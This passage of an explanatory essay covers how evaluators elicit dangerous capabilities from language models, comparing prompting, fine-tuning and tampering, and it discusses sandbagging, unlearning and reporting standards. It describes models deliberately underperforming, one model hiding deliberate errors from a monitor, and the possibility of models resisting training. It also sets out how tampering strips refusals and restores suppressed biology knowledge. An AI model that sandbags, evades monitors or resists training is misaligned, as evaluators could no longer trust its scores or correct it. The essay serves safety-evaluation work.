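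The estimates also come from older models, such as GPT-3 and PaLM, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on somewhat newer ones. Developers now train their models to reason at length, so released models already do much of what a clever prompt added in 2022. The gains from fine-tuning have probably shrunk for the same reason, which would fit the small effects in the gpt-oss study and METR's GPT-4 experiment.

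A comparison of the two methods is fairer when both use the same examples. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) recovered 17.5% of the performance gap between a weaker and a stronger model with few-shot prompting and 38.8% with fine-tuning. They caution that the two figures are not perfectly comparable.

### Large gains from ordinary fixes

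Some of the biggest jumps on record seem to have come from fixing the test set-up. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog, collected several in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (2025). He says he picked them because they were bad, so they show how far wrong an evaluation can go but not the typical size of the error.

Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on part of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24, so the gap between the two teams' scores was ten times the gap Anthropic measured between the two models. Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes they were not comparable because Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, perhaps for a good reason, and faults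 the company for not explaining.

The other is the jump from 5% to 100% in cyber test scores. Meta had run the tests and concluded from the low scores that its model was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated them with better elicitation and got full marks on one set. In Stein-Perlman's view the model still had no dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta reached the right conclusion from evidence that did not support it. The 95-point gain measures how much of the original failure was unrelated to the model's ability, not how dangerous the model is.

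Stein-Perlman mentions missing tools, giving up early and badly formatted answers as common causes of low scores. Users can fix all of these without training, and most would count as spurious under METR's guidelines. These failures also distort experiments on fine-tuning. A model that fails because it formats its commands wrongly will improve a great deal after training on correct examples, and the evaluators may conclude that it has learned to hack. If they fix the set-up first, the same training may add almost nothing.

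Counting repeated attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate could probably be improved easily. The password-locked experiments partly support this, because reinforcement learning worked when the weak model sometimes succeeded and stalled when it almost never did. Repeated attempts are therefore an easy way to find tasks on which reinforcement learning is likely to help. They are much less informative about tasks the model never solves, where training on good examples may still reveal an ability that retries and reinforcement learning can't.

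## When does a fine-tuned score show that a model is not dangerous?

A low score after fine-tuning is good evidence that a model is not dangerous if the training would have brought out the ability had it been there, and if the score is far enough below the threshold to allow for better methods people find after the test. Both conditions are easier to meet for skills that a computer can grade than for skills that an expert must judge. In experiments on versions of one small open model, fine-tuning nearly always brought out at least as much ability as the best prompts did, but the exceptions are a reason to leave a margin.

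### What people could do and what the model could do

In an analysis for Redwood Research, Josh Clymer treats a capability evaluation as an estimate of the worst a model could do in a particular setting. For example, a developer might worry that an AI coding assistant will insert backdoors (hidden weaknesses) into the company's software. The developer chooses a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors per month, and builds practice tasks that resemble the real work. A red team gets the model to insert as many backdoors as it can despite monitoring. The developer then uses the result to estimate how many the model might insert in real use. Fine-tuning improves only the red team's step, so even excellent fine-tuning gives a poor bound if the practice tasks are unrealistic.

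Clymer separates human-bounding elicitation from generalization-bounding elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a person could do with the model, and the developer justifies that bound by comparing the red team's labour and skill with the adversary's. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do by itself if real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. For this, the developer needs a stand-in that behaves at least as badly as the original model plausibly could.

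The difference between what people can get a model to do and what the model is able to do matters most when the model is sandbagging. Suppose a red team gets no useful hacking help from a model because the model is holding back. A less skilled criminal group would probably get none either, so the score may still be a fair upper bound on what that group could do with the model's help. But the score doesn't bound what the model could do if it stopped holding back. Most of Clymer's argument concerns this second, harder case, though many of the weaknesses he identifies would also lower a red team's score in the first.

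### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

A developer who only prompts a helpful-only model has to argue that nothing is still lowering the score. Clymer proposes that the developer first list every plausible cause of underperformance, such as sandbagging, a remaining aversion to harm, and a habit of imitating people. Imitation would lower the score on a task such as fooling a detector that reads the model's internal activity, because a model that answers as a person would is not working out what would fool the detector.

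Helpful-only training should remove any cause of underperformance that also appears during that training. Aversion to harm probably appears, since a model that is reluctant to help with one dangerous task will tend to be reluctant to help with others, and the developer can include a few such tasks in the training. Sandbagging may not appear, because a model could underperform on only the few tasks that matter most, so the developer needs a separate argument that sandbagging is unlikely.

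Results from real models fit this reasoning fairly well. Open reluctance was rare in Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5, whereas training Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging models to stop refusing recovered none of their hidden capability. The weak point is Clymer's list, which he doesn't present as complete. It omits the poor calibration that experts noticed in the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1. That variant's training may have made its calibration worse.

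A developer can argue that sandbagging is unlikely by showing that the model is unable to think of the strategy, that its scores follow the trend set by earlier models, or that it fails hard questions and passes easy ones in the usual pattern. Underperforming on only a few tasks may also leave a suspicious gap, while ordinary training is likely to correct underperformance on many. This argument is weakest for unusual skills, such as fooling a detector, where nobody knows what score to expect.

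When Clymer wrote, he thought that models were barely capable of such reasoning and that prompting a helpful-only model would be enough. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has hidden most of its deliberate errors from a monitor when OpenAI told it to. This is evidence that the model is able to sandbag, though not that it is inclined to. A developer can therefore no longer argue that a frontier model would be unable to sandbag, and has more reason to fine-tune.

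### What fine-tuning has to get right

Fine-tuning can correct underperformance only if the underperformance shows up in the training tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who puts five at random in the training set and five in the test set. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task lands in the test set, where training never touches it. If it holds back on two, the chance that both land there is

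(5/10) × (4/9) ≈ 0.22,

and for three it is about 0.08. Collecting a hundred unrelated tasks wouldn't help with a model that holds back on one, because the chance would still be 50%. The developer needs several tasks of each important kind, so that every kind appears on both sides of the split.

Developers also keep training tasks separate from test tasks to avoid training the model on the test itself. The more the two sets differ, the more easily selective underperformance can survive the training. It survived in Taylor and colleagues' model Oak, which underperformed only on hacking.

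In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from text that somebody else wrote, but in the test it has to continue its own. A model that predicts an expert's next sentence well may therefore still give a poor answer when it writes every sentence itself. Clymer suggests mixing human passages into the model's own text at irregular points during training. He would also treat it as a warning if the gap grows between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it writes them.

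The training also has to reward better work. It doesn't when the people who write the demonstrations are worse at the task than the model, or when human graders can't tell its best work from mediocre work. People can compensate to some extent by spending a week on an answer that the model produces in five minutes. But a model may do best by working in a way no person would. Clymer notes that AI agents on METR's RE-Bench tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. An agent trained to copy the experts might well have done worse.

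This problem already exists for some biology tests. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so fine-tuning it on demonstrations from those experts could easily have lowered its scores. The experts could still teach it something about laboratory work that the tests don't cover.

When reinforcement learning stalls because the model never succeeds, people can help by suggesting strategies, checking that the model carries them out, and writing steps themselves if its attempts are still poor. A sufficiently capable model might deliberately resist training, in which case a low score would be weaker evidence than it appears.

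Training that rewards better work should usually correct underperformance completely, since "try your best" is a simple lesson and removing refusals takes few examples. The experiments on password-locked models mostly support this. However, rare underperformance is harder to remove. If a model holds back on one training task in a hundred, correcting this raises its average training score by at most one point, so the training only weakly discourages it. That hardly matters if the threshold is an average score, but it matters a great deal if success on any one of the hundred tasks would be dangerous.

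Some abilities may not come from training on the task. Clymer gives the example of a model that learns on the job for a month but has only practised learning over a few days. The developer might have no workable way to train the model over a month, or to find out how well it could do at its best.

A low score after fine-tuning is most convincing for a skill such as solving hacking puzzles, where there are many similar tasks, a computer can check the answers, and the model already succeeds sometimes. It is least convincing for planning a long laboratory project or choosing a research direction. Developers currently rely on weakness in those skills when they place a model below their higher thresholds.

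### Does fine-tuning overstate the danger of a closed model?

Fine-tuning can teach a model things it did not know, but users can't fine-tune a model that is available only through an API with no fine-tuning service. A fine-tuned score may therefore be higher than any score those users could get, and a developer who relies on it might restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

Overestimating a model's capability does no harm if the score is still below the threshold. If a model can't do the task even after fine-tuning on it, users who can only write prompts are unlikely to get it to do the task. Overestimation is a problem only when the model's score crosses the threshold after fine-tuning but not before.

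The reply assumes that training draws out at least as much as the best prompts do. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They suppressed its knowledge of hazardous biology using eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge. They saved eight snapshots for each method and added one public model, for a total of 65 versions. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering, which change the model's weights or internal activity.

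The table shows percentage scores on WMDP-Bio for the original model and for the best snapshot from four of the eight methods. Random guessing would score about 25%.

| Version | Before any attack | Best prompt-based attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Random Misdirection | 26 | 34 | 57 |
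| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge within 16 training steps, even though prompting alone would have suggested that most of these models had lost it. The exception was the model treated with Tamper Attack Resistance, which had damaged it so badly that it often struggled to write fluently.

Tampering raised the original model's score by only one point, so it can't have taught the model much biology. The far larger gains on the other versions must come mostly from knowledge they already had. An evaluator who suspects that a fine-tuned score reflects new learning can check by applying the same training to a model whose knowledge hasn't been suppressed and measuring how much its score rises.

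The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 versions. The UK AI Security Institute also contributed an attack that most of the researchers could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 versions. Che and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate of what unforeseen prompts could achieve.

That is a fair summary for models with suppressed knowledge, but five failures in 65 is a lot for a supposed upper bound. All the versions also come from one small model, so they are far from 65 independent tests. On the original model, which had no suppressed knowledge, the best prompt-based attack beat the best tampering attack by four points, and most models in a dangerous-capability evaluation are more like that one. The safest estimate is therefore the higher of the prompting and training scores, after a serious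 attempt at both.

Fine-tuning is also better for estimating the most users could get out of a model than for predicting how much they will get. The results of milder interventions, such as training on harmless text or deleting some of the weights, tracked the success of prompt-based attacks more closely. If a closed model passes a threshold only after fine-tuning, its developer could use these milder interventions to estimate what ordinary users might reach. A developer that relies on this lower estimate also has to withhold fine-tuning access and keep the weights secure.

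### Can evaluators match what people will do after release?

The opposite objection is that a fine-tuned score is too low, because an evaluation team has a deadline, a limited budget and perhaps a few hundred training tasks, while the rest of the world has years. Clymer replies that published advances help the red team as well as the adversary, so a team that could outdo a lone terrorist should still be able to after those advances, as long as the developer repeats the test.

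Evaluators can also automate much of the search for a good training method. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and tampering, or about 7,500 trials. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Every model reached at least 0.74 while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a general-knowledge test.

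The method that was usually strongest ranked first on only 14 of the 21 models, so an evaluator who relied on it alone would have missed the worst result on up to a third of them. Weak attacks were even more misleading. One defence reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weakened attack, but under the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences in that comparison kept any model's score below 0.82.

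Hossain and colleagues measured how willing the models were to help and how good the help appeared, but did not test whether the models could do anything dangerous. Most of the models also had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though early trials on two larger ones gave similar results. The study is strong evidence that refusals offer little protection once people have the weights. It is only an example of how someone might search for better ways to train a model in biology or hacking.

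A low score can be misleading if fine-tuning has damaged the model's general ability. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to maximise harmfulness without protecting its general ability, its general knowledge score fell from 59% to 18%. That version would have scored low on a dangerous-capability test because of this damage. Evaluators should therefore test general ability before and after fine-tuning, and discard a version that has lost much of it.

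Automated graders may not detect that fine-tuning has damaged a model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on harmless multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions. Some of the models then answered dangerous requests with a single character, and a widely used safety classifier labelled many of those answers unsafe. This damage can make a model look more dangerous on a compliance test but less dangerous on a skill test.

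No amount of searching covers methods that nobody has invented, so the developer also needs a safety margin. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the fine-tuned model scores 45%, with a standard error of 4 points. The top of the 95% confidence interval is

45 + 1.96 × 4 ≈ 53%.

If the developer expects better methods to add eight points while the model is in use, a cautious estimate is 61%, which is slightly too high even though the original score looked comfortably low. The figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a 15-point gap on a small test can be less reassuring than it sounds.

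A developer can also use the margin to decide when to test next. If better methods raise the score by two points a month, the seven-point gap between 53% and 60% would close in three and a half months. A developer that controls access can retest before then, but an open-weight model needs a margin that will last as long as people might use the model. The second objection is therefore largely right about open-weight models, while for closed models it is mainly an argument for regular retesting.

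### How small increases add up

Developers often compare a new model with models that people can already get. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes absolute risk, the total risk, from marginal risk, the difference from some baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate, because catastrophes are too rare to measure their probability directly. If a new model adds nothing to what attackers can do with models they can already download, keeping it private may prevent very little harm. That is a reason to release it, but it doesn't show that the model is not dangerous.

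Whether a fine-tuned score shows that a model is not dangerous depends largely on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI systems with one that already includes the riskiest models available. OpenAI's High threshold in biology uses the first baseline, since it concerns help beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. OpenAI used the second when it compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 and other open models.

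With the second kind of baseline, every release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open model scores 40% on a dangerous task, the threshold is 60%, and developers consider an increase of three points negligible. After seven releases, each three points better than the last, the score is 61%. Every developer has followed the rule, but the seventh has published a model above the threshold. Compared with a fixed baseline, the seventh model's increase is 21 points, far more than the three considered negligible.

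Wallace and colleagues warned about this process in their gpt-oss study. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use different baselines, so the total risk can more easily rise undetected. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that developers should express an increase in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. It also describes a trap in which each company takes more risk because it expects its competitors to do so.

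Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six companies' safety policies referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

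Even with those conditions, the reasoning depends on facts about attackers that are hard to check. Attackers have to know that the competitor's model is dangerous and be able to switch to it easily. Using both models together must also give them no advantage, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely because models have different strengths. To make the comparison, a company also has to estimate the abilities of the competitor's model, when it is already difficult to estimate those of its own.

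Comparisons also go out of date for reasons unrelated to the next release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison on release day does not show how much harm an open-weight model could eventually cause, and proposes explicit triggers for repeating the comparison. The framework would still allow lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. That seems reasonable while the frontier is below the danger level, but several frontier models are now above it in biology or cybersecurity, so it is much less reassuring that a model is behind them.

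### What a report has to state

A reader can judge an upper bound only if the developer explains how it got the number. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. It covers only the reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a poor test if it describes the test clearly enough for readers to see that it is poor.

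The table lists the items that matter most for an upper bound.

| What the developer should report | Why it matters for the bound |
|---|---|
| The kind of actor and the route to harm | The bound holds only for a stated actor |
| The version tested, and how its abilities differ from the released model's | An earlier snapshot may be weaker |
| Which safeguards were on, and how far refusals affected the results | Refusals can lower the score |
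| Prompts, tools, number of attempts, resource limits and any fine-tuning data | Readers can compare the effort with what the actor could manage |
| Results under other test conditions | They show how much each kind of elicitation added |
| Confidence intervals and the number of runs | They help to set the safety margin |
| What result would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer recorded this beforehand | The developer can't quietly move the threshold |
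| Expected improvement over the next 3 to 6 months, or 12 to 24 months for open weights | The bound has to last as long as the decision |

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing the model both with and without safeguards. They note that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, perhaps because helpful-only training had damaged the version without safeguards. They also prefer human experts to other models as a baseline, because comparisons with increasingly capable models can hide that a model's absolute level of ability is worrying.

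Some of these details could help an attacker or a competitor. Under the standard, a developer may leave them out if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, that then vouches publicly for the work. To get full marks for elicitation, a developer must describe its fine-tuning data, so this exception will often be necessary.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included two of the most important for judging an upper bound: a full account of elicitation and a statement of what evidence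 would have changed the conclusion.

A missing detail, such as which version of a test was used, can change what a score appears to show. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct option per question, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio later used a harder version, in which the model has to select every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been unable to measure further improvement.

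Reporting has improved since then, though OpenAI still hasn't explained how its biology scores combine into a decision. Under STREAM, developers should describe any fine-tuning they did, but a developer that did none can still fully satisfy the elicitation criterion. A reader of such a report should look for the developer's reason for not fine-tuning, and for an argument that nobody who might obtain the model could fine-tune it themselves.
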